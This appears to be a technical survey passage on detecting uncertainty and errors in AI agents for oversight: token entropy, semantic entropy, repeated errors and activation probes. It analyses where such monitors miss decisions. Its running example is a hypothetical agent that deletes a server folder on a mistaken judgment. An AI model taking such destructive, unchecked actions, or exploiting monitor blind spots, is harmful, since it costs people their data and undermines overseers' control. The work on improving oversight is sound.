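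The other experiment used reinforcement learning, but updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy instead of every token in an attempt. Compared with training on all tokens, this raised the score of the largest model, Qwen3-32B, from 55.8 to 63.5 on the 2024 AIME problems and from 45.6 to 56.7 on the 2025 problems. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the gain was 4.1 points for the 32B model, 3.0 for the 14B model and 0.5 for the 8B model. Training on only the other 80% of tokens did much worse.

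These results lacked a control, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) later added in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base on a random fifth of the tokens and reached 97.8% of the score from training on all of them. In a second setup, the average scores were 34.35 for high-entropy tokens, 34.39 for all tokens and 33.70 for a random fifth, and repeated runs differed by about as much as these scores did. Nearly matching full training with a fifth of the tokens therefore doesn't show that those tokens are special. But the control covers only the 8B model, where Wang and colleagues had also found almost no gain, so it doesn't explain their larger gains. It also makes the failure of training on the low-entropy 80% more informative, because a shortage of tokens can't have caused it.

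Even so, a token can be useful for learning without being a fork. The size of a token's training update depends on how much its probability can change, and a probability already near 100% can change very little.

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) studied four pairs of models, each a base model and a version of it trained by reinforcement learning. The trained model preferred a different next token at only 1% to 4% of positions, and entropy at those positions was 8 to 13 times as high as elsewhere. Replacing the base model's token with the trained model's at each of these positions made the base model match the trained model's accuracy exactly, while random replacements did not help.

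The exact match follows almost automatically from the design, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. Both models always took their most likely token, so correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's text. The high entropy is also partly automatic, because a small change in a model can reverse the order of two tokens with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.40, but not of two at 0.99 and 0.01.

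In a more informative test, Akgül and colleagues used the trained model's token only where the base model's entropy exceeded a threshold, and kept the base model's token everywhere else, even where the two models disagreed. This changed between 1.2% and 8.3% of tokens. It matched the trained model's performance in one of the four pairs, came close in another and recovered a substantial part of the gain in the other two. So in mathematics, many of the choices that separate a weaker model from a stronger one are made at high-entropy tokens.

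Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) ran the most direct test in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They used the jump in entropy from one token to the next, because entropy often stays high for a while after a decision and the jump marks where the high entropy began. For each of 500 mathematics problems, they took one response and picked five positions from the 10% with the largest jumps and five from the 10% with the smallest. They then regenerated the rest of the response 16 times from each position. The number of different final answers, divided by 16, averaged 0.63 after large jumps and 0.47 after small ones.

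That difference is real but modest. On average, 16 continuations gave about ten different answers from the high-entropy positions and between seven and eight from the others. Redrawing from any position also redraws every later token, so the variety in answers may not come from the token at the cut. An earlier cut leaves more to redraw, and the comparison as described does not match the two groups for position. Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing different tokens at the same position.

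Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu then used entropy jumps to choose where their sampling method should go back and try again. On the same problems, this gave higher accuracy than choosing at random, but the gain depended heavily on the model. Accuracy rose from 67.4% to 71.9% with Qwen2.5-7B and only from 68.7% to 68.8% with Phi-4-mini.

### What the compression experiments test

*Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) challenges the idea that entropy picks out the important parts of a model's reasoning. Developers want to shorten this reasoning because processing long texts takes a lot of compute. Some earlier studies reported success from keeping the low-entropy parts, and others from keeping the high-entropy parts, but few compared their method with random selection.

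The new study did so with six models from the gpt-oss, Gemma 4 and Qwen3 families, on mathematics, logic puzzles and science questions. It ranked the sentences in each piece of reasoning by average entropy, kept the highest or lowest up to a set length, then gave the shortened text back to the model and made it answer immediately. With gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME problems, when at least half the text was removed, keeping random sentences preserved 78% to 90% of the original accuracy. Keeping high-entropy sentences preserved 60% to 89%, and keeping low-entropy ones 40% to 79%. Across all six models, on these problems and a set of logic puzzles, keeping high-entropy sentences scored below random selection in all twelve comparisons, though sometimes only slightly.

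Keeping single tokens with low entropy did seem to help in mathematics. The advantage came from numbers, which tend to have low entropy because there are only ten digits to choose from, and it disappeared once the researchers excluded them.

This is a strong objection to using entropy to measure how much content a passage carries. It is much weaker against using entropy to mark forks, because a reader could often do without the sentence that determines an outcome. Suppose the server agent writes, "These look like temporary files. The folder takes up 40 GB. Since the files are temporary, I'll delete it." The word "temporary" in the first sentence determined what would happen. But if that sentence is removed, the model will still give the same answer, because the third sentence contains the decision. The agent copied the folder's size from a listing, so that number was never in doubt, but without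 it the model can't say how much space the deletion would free.

*What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (Papamichalis and Ruane, 2026) gives another reason for caution. In similar experiments, a quarter to a half of the accuracy came from places where the reasoning already stated the answer, so the model could copy it. Random selection can do well by including one of these places. After the stated answers were removed, no method of scoring tokens, including entropy, beat keeping a random unbroken block of text.

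The objection does apply if a reviewer with little time is shown only the high-entropy sentences of a long run. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection* suggests that the reviewer would learn no more about where the reasoning was heading from these sentences than from random ones, and perhaps less. Entropy may help to decide when to look, but the reviewer then needs the surrounding text.

### High entropy that only changes the wording

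Suppose the server agent is explaining its plan and has written "This will". The next word is "free" with probability 0.40, "save" with 0.35 or "recover" with 0.25, followed by the number of gigabytes. The entropy is 1.56 bits, so a trigger set at 1 bit fires. Whichever word the agent picks, it later archives the folder 90% of the time and deletes it 10% of the time. The outcome is still undecided, but the choice of word doesn't affect it, so the review comes at the wrong moment.

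*Reasoning Pattern Matters* (Pang, Cao and Luo, 2025) gives a real case in which a model's probability was split between "company" and "company's". Such cases appear to be common. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorted tokens by role and found that most planning tokens had high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens were used for planning. Most of the others were choices between ways of phrasing the same thing. The 10% figure may understate how many high-entropy tokens decide the outcome, since the choice between "8" and "9" in the physics question decided the answer but was part of a calculation rather than planning.

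The probability of the token the model wrote may be a better guide to changes of direction than entropy. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) compared the 1% of tokens with the highest entropy to the 1% with the lowest probability. The high-entropy group consisted mostly of items such as "sqrt", "times" and line breaks, while the low-probability group often included "But", "Wait" and "Alternatively".

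An obvious remedy is to ignore tokens that only give the text its shape. *TreeAdv* (2026), a training method that starts new attempts at high-entropy tokens, keeps a list of tokens where it never does so, including spaces and brackets. Papamichalis and Ruane offer a more precise version. They divide the vocabulary into connecting or formatting tokens, such as "wait" and line breaks, and everything else, which they call content. The entropy then splits exactly into three parts:

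H = H(connective or content) + s × H(which connective) + (1 − s) × H(which content)

Here s is the probability that the next token is a connective. Suppose the agent is equally likely to write a connective or go straight on. It has eight equally likely connectives to choose from and only one way to go on. The entropy is 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5 bits, all of it from whether to write a connective and which one. At another position, the agent has no chance of writing a connective and is equally likely to write "copy" or "delete", so the entropy is 1 bit. The first position has higher ordinary entropy, but its content entropy is zero, compared with 1 bit at the second.

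In models trained heavily on mathematics or on the output of a reasoning model, connectives and formatting made up 26% to 41% of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. A filter that skips these tokens could therefore prevent many useless reviews, but it would also remove some real forks, since a model may reconsider after writing "Wait" and continue after writing "So". Papamichalis and Ruane measured how much the choice of connective reveals about the next content token and found a clear link in one reasoning model. The fork between $3,528 and $504 was an opening bracket, the kind of token that *TreeAdv* ignores.

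Other evidence suggests that many connectives are dispensable. *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied tokens on which a smaller model's predictions kept differing from those of the larger model training it. These were mostly formatting, digits and words such as "So" and "Wait", and knocking them out had a negligible effect on the smaller model's reasoning. The study selected tokens by this disagreement, not by entropy, so the result bears only on the role of such words. Whether "Wait" matters probably depends on the model and on where the word occurs, and a fixed list of words can't account for either.

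### Low entropy after an earlier choice

The opposite mismatch is more worrying, because it leads to a missed review instead of an unnecessary one. Suppose the server agent reads a file listing and writes "These look like", followed by "temporary" with a probability of 0.6 or "archived" with a probability of 0.4. It nearly always deletes the folder after writing "temporary" and leaves it alone after writing "archived". This time it writes "temporary", and when it reaches the command fifty tokens later, "delete" has a probability of 0.99.

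The entropy at the command was only 0.08 bits, so the agent was almost certain of the token that did the damage, and a trigger that checks only command names would not have fired. The outcome was decided at the word "temporary", where the entropy was 0.97 bits, so a trigger set at 1 bit would have missed that too. A lower threshold would catch it, but would also flag many more harmless choices of wording.

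The choice can also come before the agent writes anything. If its instructions or training make deletion nearly certain from the first token, the outcome distribution stays about the same throughout the run, with no fork. Entropy will still rise and fall as the agent writes, but the peaks will be unrelated to the deletion.

*Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) identified the step in each run where an agent made a critical decision, such as moving from scanning its material to verifying what it had found. In 79.2% of cases, the average entropy of that step was above the average for the whole run. The other 20.8% were typically short runs or easy questions with one obvious path. As a rough estimate, a trigger that fired on every above-average step would miss a fifth of these decisions. It would also fire on many ordinary steps, but the study's figures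 don't show how many.

Whole sentences may be a better unit for locating decisions than tokens. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured a sentence's importance by how much the final answers changed when the model wrote something different in its place. Sentences in which the model planned or reconsidered earlier steps mattered more than those in which it recalled facts or did calculations. But changing a sentence once may not be enough. *Thought Branches* (2025) found that reasoning models often bring back an idea after it is removed, so the study also measured how many times the idea has to be removed before it stops returning. If the server agent is already very likely to delete the folder, replacing "temporary" with "archived" may only delay the decision by a few sentences.

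Pang and colleagues substitute other likely tokens at the positions with the highest entropy and count how often the continuations end in a different answer. With five positions, two substitutes for each and ten continuations per substitute, their method needs 100 continuations, against at least 6,000 for a full Forking Paths Analysis of a 200-token response. This filters out harmless choices of wording, but the method would never examine the "delete" at 0.08 bits because it tests only the highest-entropy positions. If an agent's continuations run commands, the overseer also needs a copy of the server on which the agent can delete the folder without losing anything.

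## Semantic entropy: uncertainty about meaning instead of wording

A model that splits its probability between "free", "save" and "recover" has high token entropy, even if all three words continue the same plan. Semantic entropy ignores splits like this. Measuring it involves asking the model the same question several times, grouping the answers by meaning and calculating how widely they spread over the groups. This works well for detecting mistakes that vary between attempts, but it misses wrong answers that the model gives every time. It is also harder to use on an agent's actions than on short answers, because someone has to decide which actions count as the same.

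### The algorithm

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes their paper as the foundational work. The best-known version is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024).

The model answers a question several times, with enough randomness for the answers to differ. A second model then checks which answers entail each other. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if the entailment holds in both directions, so "on Tuesday morning" and "on Tuesday" stay apart. The check takes the question into account, because "Paris" on its own doesn't assert anything about France. To save comparisons, the software checks each new answer against one member of every existing group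 and starts a new group if none of them match. The last step is the usual entropy formula, applied to groups:

SE = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

Here c is a group and P(c) is its probability. One way to estimate P(c) is to add up the probabilities the model gave to the answers in the group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. The discrete version uses the group's share of the answers. It needs only the text, and Farquhar and colleagues found it performs about as well.

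Suppose an overseer asks the server agent ten times when the folder was last backed up, and gets ten differently worded answers. If every wording counts separately, each has a share of 0.1 and the entropy is 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten answers. If all ten mean Tuesday, they form one group and the semantic entropy is 0. If six mean Tuesday, three mean Wednesday and one means never, the three groups contribute 0.442, 0.521 and 0.332 bits, for a semantic entropy of 1.30 bits. The entropy over wordings is 3.32 bits in both cases, so an overseer couldn't use it to tell an agent that always gives the same day from one that gives three incompatible answers.

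Semantic entropy depends on how finely the checker separates meanings. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The checker put these in different groups, which made the model look uncertain even though the answers were compatible.

### What it detects in short answers

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning the model could answer differently if sampled again. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes named the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D.

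The researchers tested semantic entropy on questions about trivia, general knowledge and life sciences, on real Google searches and on simple maths problems. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest. The paper does not claim to address models that are consistently wrong because of a misconception in their training data, that reason in a systematically faulty way, or that systematically mislead the user.

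Longer texts need an extra step. If the software redraws one sentence of a biography, the model may write about the person's family in one draw and their career in the next, simply because it could cover these topics in either order. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split each biography into single claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and measured semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. The same problem arises with agents. The server agent may list the files first in one draw and read the backup log first in another, although it would do both in either case.

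### The cost of sampling

Drawing ten samples at every step makes an agent generate about ten times as much text, and the entailment checks add more computation. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 ways of detecting false output on 17 datasets and found that collecting the evidence a detector needs often takes up most of the computation.

Using few samples makes the estimate too low. If the true probabilities of three meanings are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two samples will agree 46% of the time and five samples 8% of the time. Whenever they all agree, the estimated entropy is zero instead of 1.30 bits. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that the discrete version is too low at practical sample sizes, and corrects it by estimating the number of meanings, including those the samples missed. That number on its own detected wrong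 answers better than many measures that are more complicated.

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, use Bayesian estimation to get more information from each sample. Their method starts with a range of possible distributions over meanings and narrows it with every new answer. It also uses the fact that a meaning is at least as probable as all its wordings seen so far combined. If the model gave its first answer a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05, so the entropy is probably low even with only one sample. If the probability was 0.05, the entropy could still be almost anything. The method can keep sampling until its estimate is precise enough, so that hard questions get more samples than easy ones.

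On average, this needed 59% as many samples as the original method to reach the same AUROC. The advantage is largest when samples are few. With Llama 3.2 on trivia questions, two samples gave an AUROC of 0.77, against 0.70 for the discrete version, and five samples gave 0.79 against 0.78. The method needs the probability of each answer, which not every provider returns. The bound is also less useful for long answers, because any exact wording of a long answer has a tiny probability. Another way to save samples is to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from a single run.

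### Deciding whether two actions are the same

Suppose the overseer asks the server agent for its next command ten times without running any of them. Three commands delete the folder with one program, three delete it with another program, and four move it to an archive. The entropy is 1.57 bits if the commands are grouped by exact text (3/3/4) and 0.97 bits if they are grouped by effect (6/4). The overseer needs the second figure, but the software can compute it only if someone specifies that the two deletion commands do the same thing.

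Lin and colleagues point out that the text of two actions often doesn't show whether they are equivalent. Two different database queries can return the same result, and the same call to an online service can return different results once its data has changed. Whether two clicks on a web page are equivalent depends on what the agent is trying to do. They conclude that semantic entropy over actions needs a definition of equivalence written for the task, which standard entailment models don't supply.

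*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) tested semantic entropy on structured tool calls with eight open models. Grouping sampled calls by entailment did substantially worse than requiring them to match exactly. Comparing the calls' syntax trees, which ignores the order of the arguments, raised the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.74. But the total probability of a single call, which needs no extra samples, reached 0.76. These differences are small, and semantic entropy caught up on answerable requests when the researchers drew 30 samples or raised the temperature to 1.5. It stayed behind when the set included requests for which the right response was to make no call.

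Tool calls leave the model less room to vary its output. The average token probability was 0.97, compared with 0.71 on ordinary factual questions, and the samples formed 3.4 groups on average instead of 6.4. In one example, the model wrongly added the year 1882 as an argument. All the samples repeated the mistake, so comparing them didn't reveal it, but the token where it began had a slightly lower probability. For tool calls, then, token probabilities may be more informative than comparing samples, and may take less compute.

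Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found in *Functional Entropy* that entailment models put nearly all programs into one group, even when the programs did different things. They replaced the entailment model with a language model that judges whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. On Python problems, this gave an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86, depending on which model wrote the code. Entailment gave 0.50 to 0.53 for four of the five models and 0.74 for the other. The gain was smaller for Java, where the new method scored 0.63 to 0.70. Five samples worked almost as well as ten.

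No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so the judge will make some mistakes. It rarely grouped programs that behaved differently, but it wrongly separated 10% to 18% of the Python responses from equivalent ones, and possibly over 40% of the SQL responses. Wrongly separating equivalent programs is the safer mistake for a trigger, since it causes unnecessary reviews instead of missed ones.

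The alternative is to run the programs. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) groups programs that give identical outputs on a set of test inputs. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) does the same and also accounts for how far apart the groups are. Both methods depend on which inputs are tested. For example, two clean-up scripts may behave the same on every test folder but differently on a folder that holds the only copy of some records.

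### Work on agents in 2026

One approach avoids sampling by fixing the list of possible actions in advance. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) studies an agent that can use 16 tools or reply to the user. The paper reads the probability of each of these 17 actions from the token probabilities and computes entropy over the actions, which excludes uncertainty about phrasing and formatting. It also adds up the probability of the seven tools that change data and, separately, of the two that re-read it. These totals would let an overseer see whether the agent is becoming less likely to check before it acts. But the entropy doesn't show which action is likely, and it doesn't measure uncertainty about a tool's arguments, such as which folder to delete.

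Where actions are more varied, researchers translate or group them after sampling. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026) compares two kinds of tool interface for agents, one of them a command line. It samples several responses at the same point in a task, translates each into an action, and computes entropy over those actions. It counts untranslatable responses separately, so that malformed output isn't mistaken for uncertainty about which action to take. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) has a language model merge equivalent actions before a vote and tells it to keep actions separate when in doubt. For example, it must not merge searches for "apple store" and "apple id login".

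*Scaling, Benchmarking, and Reasoning of Vision-Language Agents for Mobile GUI Navigation* (2026) runs phone-operating agents repeatedly and looks for dense clusters among their actions, treating each cluster as one decision. It treats rare actions outside the clusters as noise because they add almost nothing to the entropy. This is reasonable for measuring how varied an agent's decisions are, but risky for oversight, because if an agent deletes the folder in one run out of a hundred, the deletion is the action the overseer most needs to see.

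Little evidence exists yet on how often agents act differently when restarted from the same point. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) replayed ten decision points in three software repairs, four to six times each. The agent's action varied between replays at five of the ten points. In one repair, the replays agreed at the earliest and latest points tested but differed at the two in between. Ten points are too few to estimate a general rate, and four matching replays don't rule out an action the agent rarely takes.

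*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) compares only a web-searching agent's final answers, not its intermediate steps. It samples the final answer several times and groups the answers by meaning. The spread across groups includes uncertainty about which search to make and how to read the results. It can also reflect weak or changing search results, so a wide spread does not necessarily mean that the model was undecided.

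Repeating a web search is usually harmless, but repeating a payment or a deletion is not. Sampling ten proposed commands has no side effects if none of them runs, but an overseer then has to judge from the text alone whether they are equivalent, or group them by a visible property, such as whether they remove data. Comparing their actual effects requires ten identical copies of the server, because the first deletion would change what the other nine commands do.

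### Errors that the model repeats

A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how well existing methods detect these errors in *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025). They took each model's most likely answer to a question and drew 15 more at a temperature of 0.5. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 samples meant the same as it, and inconsistent otherwise. They then tested each detector separately on the two types of error, along with an equal number of correct answers.

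With Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46 for self-consistent errors. Across four models and two sets of questions, the AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for inconsistent errors and from 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

The low scores follow almost directly from the definition. When all the samples agree on a wrong answer, its semantic entropy is zero, and no correct answer can score lower. A tie counts as half a success in the AUROC, so if 92% of the correct answers also had zero entropy, the AUROC would be 0.46. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such errors are.

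Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. The share of errors that semantic entropy can detect therefore fell as the models improved. These are older models answering short factual questions, so the trend may not hold for current models.

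*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probabilities could catch some self-consistent errors, because a model may repeat an answer while giving its tokens low probabilities. In Tan and colleagues' tests, this helped only a little, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.63. Classifiers trained on the model's hidden states did better, but they too were less accurate on self-consistent errors than on inconsistent ones.

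A second model is more promising, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Part of that gap may simply reflect the larger model's greater knowledge. Tan and colleagues gave the first model's answer to a second one, trained a classifier on the second model's hidden states, and combined its score with that of a classifier on the first:

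score = (1 − λ) × score from the first model + λ × score from the second

They chose the weight λ on validation data. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, the second model raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.79 to 0.87. With classifiers trained on trivia instead of science, the AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.83.

The size of the improvement depends on the second model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B, the first model's classifier alone reached 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family raised this to 0.836, and adding a Llama model of the same size raised it to 0.845. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the best result, 0.879. An overseer needs access to the internals of both models to use the combined score.

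### Reasoning makes wrong answers more alike

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether this makes their wrong answers more alike. Althoubi used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the model. Most comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because reasoning models also differ from others in their training and often in size. The two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off, and four models from other families made eight set-ups. Each set-up answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 samples.

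The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical:

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

Here n is the number of wrong answers to the problem, and nₐ is how many of them were answer a. If six wrong answers split 4/2, the index is (12 + 2)/30, or 0.47. If they split 2/2/2, it is 0.20. The table gives averages for the two Qwen3 models.

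| Problems | 8B, reasoning on | 8B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.16 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, ten options) | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.59 |

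Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.13. Several of the differences could be chance, and the ten are not independent because they come from only two models, so the main evidence is that they all point in the same direction. Reasoning also makes models more accurate, so the errors come from different, probably harder problems. Althoubi checked for this by comparing only problems that a model got wrong at least twice in both modes. One comparison had too few such problems, but the index rose in the other nine, by a median of 0.12.

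Suppose an overseer draws two answers and escalates when they differ. This check misses an error when both answers are wrong but match. When both of the 8B model's answers to a MATH-500 problem are wrong, they match 51% of the time with reasoning on and 38% with reasoning off. On the four-option science questions, they match 77% of the time with reasoning on and 65% with it off. An agent choosing between a few possible actions may be closer to the multiple-choice case.

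Reasoning still leaves the overseer with fewer errors to catch, as the share of problems on which fewer than half of the eight samples were right fell from 37% to 14%. Agreement between samples also remained a useful signal. With reasoning on, its AUROC for the 8B model fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other four sets combined. The 32B model showed the same small decline.

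For reasoning models, comparing whole answers was also more reliable than using the token probabilities within one answer. Entropy over the eight answers had an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 in every set-up, while entropy over the answer's tokens ranged from 0.39 to 0.80 within a single model, depending on the problems. Token entropy is probably less reliable because the chain of thought has already determined the answer by the time the model writes it. For example, the server agent gives "delete" a probability of 0.99 after calling the files temporary.

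Althoubi also tried to improve majority voting by giving more weight to answers with higher confidence. None of 280 combinations of method, model and problem set did significantly better than a plain vote, and the weighted vote chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. If most of the samples contain the same mistake, reweighting them rarely changes the outcome. Drawing more samples from the same model is also unlikely to expose the mistake, though a check by a different model has a better chance.

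## Probes: reading uncertainty from a model's internal activations

Token entropy and semantic entropy rely on a model's output, either its token probabilities or its sampled answers. A probe instead reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its next token. A probe needs only one run of the model, so it takes less compute than sampling several answers, and it can detect some of the wrong answers that a model repeats every time. But it has to be trained on labelled examples, and it may stop working on tasks that differ from them.

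### How to build a linear probe

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for that token. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each one. A linear probe multiplies every number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose h is (2, −1), w is (1.5, 0.5) and b is −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, so the probability is 0.82.

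The developer first chooses a layer and a position in the text. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried every layer at two positions: the last token of the question, before the model had written anything, and the last token of the answer. Middle and late layers usually worked best. The developer then runs the model on many examples, saves the activations from the chosen layer and position, and labels each example, for instance 1 if the answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. Logistic regression finds the weights that make these labels most probable. Finally, the developer tests the probe on new examples. All versions of a question should be in the same set, either training or test, because the probe could otherwise score well by recognising the question.

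A linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B has 4,097 parameters, compared with about 8 billion in the model, and it uses activations the model already computes. An overseer can therefore run the probe at every step with little extra computation. Most of the work is collecting the labels before training.

### The label determines what the score means

Probes trained on the same activations can measure very different things, depending on how the training examples are labeled. Suppose the server agent writes that the folder's last backup ran on Tuesday, then deletes the folder. The agent gives the same answer in all ten samples, but the answer is wrong. This example would be labeled low for semantic entropy, an error for correctness, and a deletion for eventual outcome. For deception, it would be labeled honest, because nothing the agent had read contradicted its claim. An overseer needs to know which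 label a probe was trained on to interpret a score of 0.9.

Kossen and colleagues trained probes to predict semantic entropy. For each question, they saved the activations for the model's most likely answer, sampled ten more answers, and used those samples to label the question as high or low in semantic entropy. The probes predicted this label with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95, and did only slightly worse when they read the question alone. Some of the highest scores came from a biomedical set with many yes-or-no questions. These tend to have low semantic entropy because few answers are possible, so a probe could do well there by recognising the type of question.

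A further test gives better evidence that the probes respond to uncertainty. For each trivia question, the researchers gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its measured semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's scores also fell, although its training data contained no such passages.

Semantic entropy labels don't require an answer key. On familiar tasks, probes trained on these labels detected wrong answers about as well as probes trained on correctness. On tasks missing from the training data, their AUROC was 0.02 to 0.11 higher. Kossen and colleagues suggest that the spread of a model's answers is easier to read from its activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on outside facts. The probes were still less accurate than drawing ten samples and, like semantic entropy itself, they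 miss wrong answers that the model always repeats.

For code, *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* (2026) builds the same kind of label by grouping generated programs according to what they do. It compares them using symbolic execution, which works out a program's behaviour for whole classes of input at once.

Probes trained on correctness labels can predict errors very early. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on trivia questions and, before the model wrote anything, predicted whether it would answer correctly. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) applied probes to long mathematics problems. After about four tokens of reasoning, they predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC above 0.8 in the best case.

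Outcome labels also describe behaviour that is neither right nor wrong, such as declining to answer. The probes in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) read only the input and predict how the model will behave over its whole response.

### Reading the outcome distribution from one run

The label can also be a full outcome distribution, which is expensive to estimate with Forking Paths Analysis. In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear probe could predict it from the activations. They analysed ten multiple-choice mathematics questions with Llama-3.2 3B and trained probes to match the outcome distribution at each token. They measured the error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

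KL = Σ o ln(o / q)

Here o is the true probability of each answer and q is the predicted probability. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. If the server agent has a 0.7 chance of archiving the folder and a 0.3 chance of deleting it, a prediction of 0.5 and 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.08, and a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.15.

The probe's error was 0.11 at the eighth layer, compared with 0.85 for always predicting the most common answer and 1.53 for giving every answer the same probability. The researchers also trained a probe on the activations of a different model, Gemma-2 2B, as it read the same text. That probe's error was 0.19, so the text itself contained much of the information, and a smaller part was specific to the model that wrote it. An overseer who can't access the acting model's weights may therefore be able to recover much of the signal by having an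 open model read the text.

However, the test was fairly easy because Zur and colleagues held out token positions instead of whole questions, and the outcome distribution is often similar at neighbouring positions. An overseer needs a probe that works on tasks it was not trained on.

They also tested when changing a model's activations can steer it towards a chosen answer. They averaged the activations from 500 responses that ended in that answer, subtracted the average from 500 that ended in other answers, and added the difference to the model's activations as it wrote.

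In one question, a book sold at 27.50 makes a 10% profit, and the model had to find the profit or loss at 25.75. The correct answer is a 3% profit. At token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the outcome distribution shifted abruptly to a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked relatively often before that token and almost never after it. Across the positions in this response, steering success and the original probability of the correct answer had a correlation of 0.57 on logarithmic scales.

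Zur and colleagues conclude that a model is easiest to steer before it has committed to an answer. If so, an overseer should intervene early. But they examined steering on only four questions, and the probability of one answer does not directly measure how undecided the model is.

### Errors that output probabilities miss

A probe can be most useful when a model makes an error without showing doubt in its output. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, created such cases from arithmetic problems with two to four steps. They replaced the answer to an earlier step with a wrong one, such as a number ten times too large, and had the model continue. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish these runs from runs on the same problems without the inserted error.

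The probe's AUROC was at least 0.985 in all five set-ups, which used Qwen and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The best signal from the token probabilities had an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69. In the one set-up with extended reasoning, peak entropy was usually lower in runs with an error than in runs without one. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it was almost always very high or very low, and answers at both extremes were wrong equally often. The probe's AUROC was also above 0.91 for every kind of error missing from its training data.

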